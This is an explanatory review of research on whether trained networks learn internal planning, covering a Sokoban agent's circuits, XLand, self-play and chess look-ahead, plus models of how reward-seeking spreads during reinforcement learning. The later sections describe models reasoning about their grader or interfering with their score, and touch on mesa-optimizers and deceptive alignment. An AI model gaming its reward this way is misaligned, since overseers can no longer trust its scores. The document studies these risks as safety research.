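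Drawn as arrows, the predictions form a map of what the agent is about to do. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change between rounds of computation. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they joined, often for several boxes at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can greatly reduce the number of paths to consider. If a path of ten pushes has three options at each step, a search from one end covers up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Two searches of five steps each cover at most 2 × 3⁵, or 486.

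In some levels, the arrows first traced a direct but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues think this shows that the network evaluates its plans. These are selected examples, so the evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence that plans exist. A broader measurement suggests that plans improve with time. In 1,000 episodes where the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

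### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan to see whether the agent's behavior changed. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and compared the results with those of random patterns of similar strength.

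| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between patterns, so the result for boxes in the first layer is only modest evidence. The third-layer results are much more convincing.

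These were handmade levels with two obvious choices. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran about 24,000 similar tests on hard levels from the standard set, using a more precise way of editing the network. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without immediately ruining the level. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and to derive the agent's steps from that.

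When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent replaying a stored route would have had trouble doing this. The plans also reach far ahead, since a probe could predict box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy.

### How the circuit works

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism. DRC(3,3) stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each layer. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, and 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of a plan. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

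The plan develops in four main ways:

1. The network places short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each segment by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Going straight has stronger weights than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These travel back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
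4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each one suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When the researchers made the negative values at obstacles positive, the network failed to erase the dead end in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also had the path channels and the weights that extend paths.

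Even part of this circuit's search algorithm was probably useful, which is relevant to the worry that gradient descent may be unable to build a search algorithm in small steps. A network that can extend a path by one square can already handle a box next to its target, and each further square makes more levels solvable. The competition between paths appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

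The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes a small change to an obstacle changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Larger levels

A DRC trained on 10×10 boards cannot play larger ones directly, because its final layers accept only a fixed number of squares. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from the network's memory. Without further training, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that were no larger than its training boards, so size was not the only difficulty. On a simple zig-zag corridor, it succeeded on boards up to 15×15 but failed on boards 16×16 and larger, regardless of how much extra computation it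 was allowed.

This failure occurs because a path's values in the circuit fade as the path gets longer. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network solved zig-zags up to 25×25. Larger multipliers could make it unstable, with plans going round in loops. The procedure for extending paths was general, but training on small boards had made it only as strong as those boards required.

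### Why generalizing is not planning

Sokoban might suggest that any agent able to solve thousands of unfamiliar levels must be planning. Research on other generated games shows otherwise.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

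The numbers are similar in *Stack more levels* (2026), which tested agents on 1,000 unseen Mario levels. One agent, the "runner", won 9.1% of them after training on 100 levels, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. But the win rate of the "killer", an agent that engages enemies, fell from 82.3% with 10,000 training levels to 68.0% with 50,000, possibly because it saw each level less often in the same total training time.

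Neither study shows planning, and Procgen's designers did not intend to test it. Procgen's games depend mainly on recognizing important objects and responding with the right movements. An agent can follow a rule such as "jump when there is a gap ahead" on levels it has never seen, without comparing possible futures. Solving a maze doesn't necessarily require planning either, because anyone who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze without loops will eventually find the exit.

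Counting levels can also overstate how much variety there is. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained simulated robots to drive to a goal using a laser scanner. One robot practised on constantly renewed open maps with scattered obstacles. It reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes, where it usually drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. A robot trained on four kinds of map succeeded 91.5% of the time on average. The first robot's maps amounted to about one situation, because a single way of driving worked on nearly all of them.

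In a second experiment, a robot with no memory beyond its last three scans succeeded 90.2% of the time on average, but only 70.3% in mazes. When Jestel and colleagues gave it directions from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, its success in mazes rose to 98.8%. They conclude that mazes require planning that a purely reactive robot cannot do. But the comparison doesn't isolate planning, because A* had a map of the whole maze and the robot could sense only what its laser reached. Adding a memory layer without A* raised success in mazes to 81.0%, so the robot had failed partly because it forgot where it had been.

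### Does gradient descent favour inner search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, disputes the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training favours search because search is compact. According to the post, compactness matters much less when the amount of computation is fixed. Gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed size and a fixed number of operations, so any operations used to compare options can't be used for a better set of direct responses. If the task has shortcuts, training should find those.

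The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Sokoban fits that exception well, because a rule like "push the nearest box to the nearest target" works on many easy levels but can be disastrous when the walls differ slightly. The DRC is therefore consistent with the post's argument, even though it contradicts the title.

The DRC's architecture also let it search with unusually little computation. The DRC applies the same weights to every square at once, so extending ten paths takes no longer than extending one. A network that had to consider its options one at a time would use more of its available computation on search. Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, though, since both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study found evidence of plans in ResNets trained on Sokoban, which lack the DRC's memory.

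How far the DRC contradicts the post also depends on the definition of search. The post counts only processes that evaluate many candidates, as A* does. In the comments, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth prefers a broader definition that covers any general method of turning an objective into a plan. The DRC compares a handful of partial paths and uses learned preferences, such as going straight, to decide which to extend. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC did not search in the strict sense, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once and scored them. The 2025 circuit analysis weakens that conclusion because it shows two routes for one box being active at the same time until one suppresses the other. One commenter had expected networks to learn this kind of mixture, in which heuristics make a limited search efficient.

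### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer needs an internal objective as well as a search procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) say that the DRC has both. They interpret the values in the path channels as a learned measure of how good each move is. Targets add to these values, obstacles subtract from them, and the DRC selects the path with the higher values.

They also show that this measure differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, so it favours short routes, but the path values contain no term for length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first. When the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, 13 and 7 squares long and each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two,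 it chose the shorter.

This is a real but mild difference between what training rewarded and what the network computes. It also makes the path values look less like an objective, since they depend partly on how a path happened to grow. Straight paths gain strength faster, and the competition between directions has built-in biases that decide ties. The network's objective is probably best described as "connect each box to a target by a passable route". This objective covers only the current board, and nothing in the findings suggests that the network represents its own training, which deceptive alignment would require.

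The DRC therefore qualifies as a mesa-optimizer in a narrow sense. There is strong evidence that it forms plans and acts on them, but much weaker evidence that it has a distinct objective. Researchers could test for one by altering the weights that recognize targets so that they respond to another kind of square. If the rest of the circuit then planned routes to those squares just as competently, the objective would be a separate part of the network that guides the search. If planning broke down, the objective and the search would be too entangled for the term "mesa-optimizer" to fit well.

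## XLand and other generators of training tasks

A Sokoban agent meets new layouts, but it always pushes boxes onto targets under the same rules. XLand, a 3D environment built by the AI company DeepMind, also varies the goal, and its later version varies the rules too. An agent that is very good at only one goal will do badly there, because it has to read each task's goal and sometimes work out the rules by experiment.

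### A world, a game and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) divides an XLand task into the world, the game and the co-players. The world is the starting state. A program assembles the ground from ready-made tiles, then places the players and some movable objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

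The game gives each player a goal made of simple statements about the world, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent cannot see me". A goal can offer several options, each of which requires one or more statements to be true. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when statement *j* of option *i* is true and 0 otherwise, the reward at each moment is

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

A goal's value is found by taking the minimum over the statements in each option and then the maximum over the options, so it is 1 when every statement in at least one option is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player gets a point for each step on which its goal holds. Players can see their own goals but not the other players' goals.

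The same goal can require very different behaviour. A player that has to be near a purple sphere only has to stand still if it starts next to the sphere. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and if the sphere rolls away, the player has to intercept or freeze it. These differences add to N, the number of situations in Hubinger's toy model that need different policies. Replacing the purple sphere with a yellow one creates a new task but hardly a new situation, so N is much smaller than the number of possible tasks.

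XLand's co-players complicate the biological comparison because they mix ecological and social pressure. Stooke and colleagues treat the co-players' actions as part of how the learner's world changes, so the mathematics does not distinguish a rival from a rolling ball. But the co-players are trained agents, and each generation adds new ones for the next to play against. If an agent trained in XLand turned out to plan, researchers could not tell from its training which pressure was responsible.

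After training on about 700,000 games, the agent earned at least some reward on every test task that humans could solve, including capture the flag, which it had never played. Stooke and colleagues describe its methods as general heuristics. It tried things until it recognised that its goal was satisfied. Whatever its goal was, it sought out other players to see what they were doing, and it tagged players who were holding an object it needed. These habits are useful in thousands of games, and an agent could follow any of them without comparing possible futures.

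### Hidden rules

XLand 2.0 adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. If the condition is "yellow sphere near black cube" and the list contains a purple cube, bringing the sphere and the black cube near each other replaces both with a purple cube. One game can have several such rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, puts the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰.

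The program can hide a rule in three ways. It can reveal only that the rule exists, conceal one object's identity wherever that object appears in the rules, or name the objects involved but not what has to happen between them. An agent with a hidden rule has to experiment, and experiments can go wrong. In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", for example, the agent has to find out which objects combine usefully.

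For this reason the agent gets several attempts, or trials, at the same task. A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state. During training each task had between one and six trials. The agent's memory carries over from one trial to the next and is wiped only when the task changes. Its weights do not need to change while it works on a task, because gradient descent has already trained the network to learn using its memory, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning.

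The agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), also receives its previous reward as an input, unlike the agent in the original XLand. It explores in its first trials, then finds a solution that works, and later often finds a better one. On human-designed tasks it had not trained on, AdA adapted about as fast as trained human players. This result is impressive, but the starting points were very different. AdA observes the world 7.5 times a second, so if the first four billion steps of its training were steps of play, they alone amount to about 17 years of continuous play.

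The team also varied the ingredients of training:

- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in these tasks. Networks that use attention to look up earlier moments did much better, and a Transformer with a long memory did best.
- **Size.** Larger networks and longer memories adapted better. The largest agent had more than 500 million parameters, including 265 million in its Transformer, and learned at first by imitating a teacher whose Transformer had 23 million.
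- **Tasks.** A larger and more complex pool of training tasks improved adaptation.
- **Curriculum.** Choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability led to much better performance, with less training, than choosing them at random.

The result for tasks is the most relevant to the toy model because it links variety to a general ability rather than a collection of tuned responses. That ability, however, is learning from experience.

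### Adapting is not planning

Suppose a task has five objects and exactly one of the ten possible pairs makes the object the agent needs. An agent that tests one pair per trial and never repeats a failed test has a 60% chance of finding the right pair within six trials. An agent without memory that picks pairs at random has a 47% chance, and it has to start guessing again even after a success. The first agent only has to try new pairs until one works and then repeat that one. To an observer, following this simple rule might look like forming and testing hypotheses, which is how the team describes AdA's exploration.

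In some XLand tasks, a test can destroy an object that the agent will need later, so the agent would do better to work out the consequences first and leave the risky test until last. Success on such tasks would be better evidence that AdA plans than its speed of adaptation is, but an agent could also succeed because it had learned to be generally cautious about using up rare objects. Unlike the evidence for the Sokoban network, which comes from its internal activity, the evidence for AdA comes from its behaviour.

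Even if researchers found a plan inside AdA, they could not conclude that it had developed from rewards alone. AdA's training algorithm, Muesli, includes a model that learns to predict rewards, the values of situations and the agent's own choices of action up to four steps ahead, or about half a second of play. Muesli uses these predictions to improve the agent's policy during training, but does not plan by searching through them before each move. Learning to make the predictions still pushes the network to represent something about its own near future, which the Sokoban network learned to do without such a push.

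How AdA receives its goals also bears on whether it could be a mesa-optimizer. The maze agent could learn to seek red things only because every door was red. AdA receives its goal as an input, and the goal changes from task to task, so a fixed preference for purple spheres or yellow floors earns very little reward. If AdA does search for ways to reach a goal, that goal is probably close to the one it was given. However, something awards points in all 10⁴⁰ tasks, and an agent might in principle learn to pursue the points instead.

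### Generators that respond to the learner

AdA's tasks depended on AdA itself, which makes it hard to call them ecological, although their world of objects and hidden rules seems to fit that label. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so the team used two methods to select better ones. In the first, the team tested each new task with AdA and with a dummy player that does nothing, and accepted the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. For example, a task that the dummy can win by standing still is useless for training.

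The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, meaning the gap between AdA's score and the best score it could have got. A new task replaces the archived task with the lowest estimated regret if its own estimate is higher. The team used only the regret from the last trial, so that the archive would contain tasks AdA still handled badly after it had time to learn. As AdA improved, more complex tasks replaced the old ones in the archive.

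Earlier systems had gone further and changed the tasks themselves. In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET, a program that they used to train simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. The program makes random changes to a course, such as wider gaps or taller stumps, and keeps the new course if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but the program regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there, and if so copies it over. Some of the resulting courses were so hard that walkers trained only on them never learned to cross them. The walkers that succeeded had trained on other courses first.

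Nothing in POET gains when a walker falls over. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues presented in 2020, comes closer to a real opponent because it trains a second network to design the levels. In one version the designer places the walls, the start and the exit of a maze. A designer that earned points whenever the learner failed would simply wall off the exit. PAIRED avoids this by training two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewarding the designer for the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Some invented scores show the effect:

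| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Reward for a purely hostile designer | Reward for PAIRED's designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several long detours | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Open room | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The hostile designer gets the most reward from the impossible maze, while PAIRED's designer gets the most from the one with detours, because the protagonist has the most to learn there. Once the protagonist has learned that maze, the designer's reward for it falls and the designer has to find another. This works very much like Humphrey's ratchet. Dennis and colleagues found that the protagonist solved unfamiliar, complicated mazes more often than agents trained on random mazes or against a purely hostile designer.

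PAIRED nevertheless lacks much of what makes social life difficult in Humphrey's account. The designer fixes the walls of a maze before the protagonist enters and cannot change them in response to what the protagonist does there. The protagonist might benefit from learning what kind of maze to expect (usually one with a reachable exit), but it has no one to deceive, appease or form an alliance with. The closest biological comparison is probably a parasite or predator that evolves along with its host or prey, which biologists count as an ecological pressure. Adaptive generators therefore provide a challenge that adjusts to the learner without a partner whose reactions the learner has to anticipate, although the two often occur together in primate groups.

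### Generated environments for language models

Developers now generate environments for language models too. An agent that handles customer service or uses software tools needs several abilities at once, and a low score doesn't show which one it lacked. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *TRACE* compares the agent's successful and failed attempts to identify the missing abilities. It then generates an environment that isolates and rewards each of them, and trains a small set of additional weights with reinforcement learning.

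In TRACE, as in AdA's curriculum, the learner's weaknesses determine what it practises. But an environment that isolates one ability also gives the learner fewer situations to handle. In the toy model, such low variety favours tuned responses, so generating more environments does not necessarily put more pressure on a network to search. The effect would depend on whether the same weights had to handle all of them.

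The order of training may also matter. Developers of language models commonly alternate between several reward functions and imitation of good examples, so the objective keeps changing. The forum post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* names three possible outcomes: "ecological generalists", conditional policies and strategy churn. A network with conditional policies could do well in many environments by behaving differently in each, much as Heesom-Green's simulated foragers could manage four seasons with a fixed list of colours.

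### Variety and the pursuit of reward

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of how a model's traits spread during reinforcement learning. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, who developed it, checked it against several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that.

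Evolutionary biologists have a standard formula for this kind of accounting, the Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + transmission

Here z is the trait, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. Suppose a model double-checks its work in 20 out of 100 attempts, and succeeds in 70% of those and 50% of the others. Average success is then 54%, and the covariance is 0.14 − 0.54 × 0.2, or 0.032. If each attempt influenced the next version of the model in proportion to its success, the share of attempts with double-checking would rise by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 percentage points. The transmission term covers any change in the trait as it is passed on.

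The covariance is the same whether or not the trait causes the success. If the model happened to use bullet points whenever it double-checked, bullet points would spread just as fast, an effect biologists call hitchhiking.

A forum post from earlier work at Apollo, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety might matter. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on habits specific to one environment. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, s is their average reward and h is the average reward of the habits, then the model's expected reward is

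R = p·s + (1 − p)·h

Reinforcement learning changes p in the direction that increases R. The change in the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − h). This change is very small when p is small, because a model that almost never reasons about reward gives training little to reinforce. It also falls to zero once the habits are as good as the reasoning, so reward-seeking has to spread before then.

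Now suppose the model trains in many environments, and that improvements in its reasoning about reward carry over between them, while habits have to be learned separately in each. Let s stay at 0.5, and let h rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 over the first 100 attempts in each environment. Each attempt shifts the log-odds by 0.5 × p(1 − p)(s − h). The table shows how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts.

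| Share of reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed, unlimited training | Environments needed, 10,000 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 102 | 102 |
| 0.01% | 1,002 | No number is enough |

When reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many environments to make it dominant. *Physics of RL* found a similar pattern, a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, and again in simulations where environments differed in how much they had in common. Those models were trained until they stopped changing, as in the middle column. With a fixed budget, extra environments help only up to a point. They keep the habits weak for longer, but if reward-seeking starts out too rare, the training run ends before it spreads, however many environments there are.

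The result depends on transfer between environments. If reasoning about reward in one environment did not encourage it in another, the competition would happen separately in each environment, and adding more would make no difference. The post also assumes that every attempt falls into one of two classes, and that better habits do not make reward-seeking more effective, though it admits this last assumption is probably unrealistic.

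### Tests so far

The evidence is better for the general approach than for the prediction about variety. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked features of a model's internal activity while the model trained on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether selection strengthened or weakened it, although the size of the change varied. The Price equation accounted accurately for these changes, which is not very surprising because the equation is true by definition when every term is measured exactly. The experiment's contribution is to show that researchers can measure those terms in a real network.

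The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a harder test because it predicts results in advance. It used a replicator equation, the biologists' formula for how types that do better than average become more common. It fitted one constant to a single training run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would increase in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. The report also used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

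Neither experiment shows that more environments produce more reward-seeking. Experiments on reward-seeking itself have compared stages of training rather than numbers of environments, and their results conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that it increased during the training of an OpenAI model, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would first teach a model to reason about reward occasionally, in environments where this helps, and then train copies of it on different numbers of those environments. If the theory is right, copies trained on more environments should need less of the initial teaching.

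### How this compares with the 2019 toy model

In both models, more varied environments favour the general method, because local habits in *Physics of RL* and tuning in the model by Hubinger and colleagues have to improve separately in each environment.

The newer model also describes how training reaches its result, while the older one assumed that it would. In the newer model, the best available strategy can still lose if it is too rare at the start. This seems to describe language models better, since they begin reinforcement learning with many strategies learned from human text, some common and some very rare. It is less useful for a network like the Sokoban agent, which started from random weights and had no planning to reinforce until training had produced some.

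However, the newer model has no counterpart to f(x), the optimization needed to build a searcher. A commenter on *Physics of RL* argues that learning to seek reward should also take some optimization. If a model still needs the local skill to get the reward, reasoning about the grader is an extra step that may not be worth learning. Accounting for this optimization would raise the number of environments needed, and if the amount grew with the variety of environments, the advantage of variety could disappear, as it can for search.

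The two models also favour different traits. Reward-seeking is only one of many strategies that transfer. Arithmetic transfers too, as the same commenter points out, and so does planning. Another commenter argues that foresight and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A planner may look for the best way to do its task without trying to change how it is scored. A model without foresight may interfere with its score because it once did so by accident and training reinforced the behaviour. More reward-seeking after varied training would therefore not be evidence of more planning.

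## Self-play and populations of learning opponents

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent responds to its moves during a game and also improves between games. PAIRED's designer network, by contrast, builds a maze but does not respond to the learner's moves inside it. Self-play opponents are the closest counterpart in AI training to the clever group-mates of the social hypothesis.

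### Why a rival might keep posing new problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone playing Go alone. Go players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. A lone player can line the edge of the board with stones and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player turns the same board and stones into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

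In a fixed world, an agent that has found the best strategy has no reason to change. But if its rival is also learning, the best strategy keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, an idea they borrow from the evolutionary arms races that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described in 1979. Faster cheetahs select for faster gazelles, which in turn select for faster cheetahs. Leibo and colleagues also count Humphrey's ratchet, an arms race within a single species, as an autocurriculum.

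An evenly matched rival also makes learning easier to start. A beginner that trains only against a grandmaster never wins, so training has no rewarded moves to reinforce. Against another beginner, it wins about half the time. When the rival learns to counter a strategy the agent relies on, the agent has to try another. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents went through six strategies in this way.

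Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, restate the argument in terms of data. An agent in a small, unchanging world eventually repeats the same actions in the same places, so its experience gives it nothing new to learn from. Other learners keep that experience changing. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that arms races are enough. They argue that as players improve in two-player zero-sum games, only a few useful strategies remain, and these beat one another in a cycle. They expect more from relationships, alliances and culture, which few training setups include.

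### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

An opponent that has stopped learning adds nothing that a single-player world could not contain. Let p(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner plays a and the opponent plays b. If the opponent chooses b with a fixed probability π(b | s), the learner faces

q(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

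Since q no longer depends on the opponent's move, it describes an ordinary single-player environment. For example, playing paper against someone who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% is the same problem as pulling a lever that wins 50% of the time, draws 30% and loses 20%. Even a grandmaster can be treated as part of the environment if their strategy is fixed. If the opponent remembers earlier moves, its memory becomes part of the state.

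When the opponent learns, π changes during training and so does q. This is the only formal difference between a learning opponent and a frozen one. A frozen opponent can still be demanding. Beating a frozen chess master requires good replies to thousands of different moves, and looking ahead may be the best way to find them. The distribution q can also change without an opponent, as in POET, where the obstacle courses change as the walkers improve.

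### Letting N grow during training

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the number of situations that need different behaviour, N, is fixed. A learning rival could make it grow. Using f(x) = 10x² again, we can compare a world where N stays at 100 with one where the rival adds a new situation for every 100 units of training effort P, so that N = P/100.

| Training effort (P) | Fixed world: best search | Fixed world: total | Growing world: situations | Growing world: best search | Growing world: total |
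|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 10,002.5 | 10,000 | 316 (capped) | 316 |

In the fixed world, more training keeps improving the tuned responses, and search soon contributes almost nothing. In the growing world, tuning alone never gets past 100, because new situations arrive as fast as training can deal with them. Only search brings improvement there, and the best amount of search rises until it takes up all of the training effort.

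However, the growth in N is an assumption. If one solid defence handles every trick, N stays at one. Search may also become harder, because the learner has to predict a rival whose behaviour grows more complicated. And a rival may go back to old tricks instead of finding new ones.

### Self-play that goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, a rival can keep changing without posing new problems. Suppose each version of an agent trains against the previous version until it wins every game. Version 1 plays rock, version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor, so a chart of win rates would show constant success, even though version 4 plays exactly as version 1 did.

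A common remedy is to train against all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose version 1 plays rock and each new version plays the best reply to the whole collection, changing its move only when another would do strictly better. Versions 2 to 4 play paper, because it does at least as well as scissors against the collection. The next six versions play scissors. The runs of the same move get longer, but the collection slowly becomes more balanced. After 109 versions it is 26% rock, 33% paper and 41% scissors, and it continues towards a third of each, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. Any single version still plays only one move and is easy to beat, so the protection comes from the population as a whole.

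Leibo and colleagues report that successful self-play programs usually train against many varied older versions of themselves. They suggest that culture played a similar role for humans. Arms races occur throughout the animal kingdom, but humans remember old solutions long enough to build on them instead of repeating the cycle. This explanation of human intelligence is speculative, but the point about memory holds in the rock-paper-scissors example.

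### Leagues and changing populations

DeepMind's AlphaStar applied this remedy to StarCraft II, a war game in which many strategies beat one another in cycles. As Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe it, AlphaStar's agents drew opponents from several separate pools, each of which forced them to handle particular strategies. Some agents in this league, called exploiters, trained mainly to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar eventually rivalled champion players, but the league was not the only source of its skill, because it had started by imitating human games. AlphaStar's results also don't show whether its networks planned.

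In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Leibo, Perolat and colleagues varied the number of rivals instead. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow when people prosper. Agents of one "species" share a network and play on many "islands", each a separate copy of the game. When a species does well on an island, more of its members play there in later episodes. The total number of agents stays at 960, so growth on one island means decline on others.

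In Clamity, one of their games, agents start as swimming larvae and can settle at any time, after which they grow a shell, filter food and can't move again. If a settled clam earns one point per step in a 250-step episode, settling at step 1 earns 249 points and settling at step 11 earns 239, so ordinary learning pushes agents to settle at once. This is a bad solution because rich patches of food lie more than ten steps away. An agent has to swim past many acceptable places to find them.

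Agents that trained alone never escaped the bad solution of settling at once, and a curiosity bonus hardly helped. On crowded islands, shells that touched earned nothing, so agents had a reason to swim outwards, and some eventually found the patches. Agents trained this way went straight to the patches even when tested alone. Training in a fixed population of 32 also worked, but less consistently, and those agents eventually went back to settling at once. Crowding therefore produced much of the benefit, and changing population sizes seem to have made it more reliable.

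The clams did not need to predict one another. A rule such as "swim well away from the start before settling" would solve the game, and the other clams mattered mainly because they took up space. Leibo and colleagues also note that several effects of population size could explain why primates in larger groups have larger brains. For example, competition might drive innovation, as it did in the clam game, or larger groups might be less likely to forget useful knowledge.

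In another game, animals earned more by eating only one kind of shrub, and each kind of shrub grew better when other animals ate its competitors. Four species with separate networks did better than a single species with one network. With several species, each network had less to learn, while the single species' network had to learn both specialisms and decide which to use.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

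Chess offers better evidence about planning, because researchers have looked inside a strong network trained through self-play. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the policy part of the network can also choose a move without search, in a single pass through its 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this part alone, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

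The researchers counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a puzzle is the network's own next move after its opponent replies. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved reduced them by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

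They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers across the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

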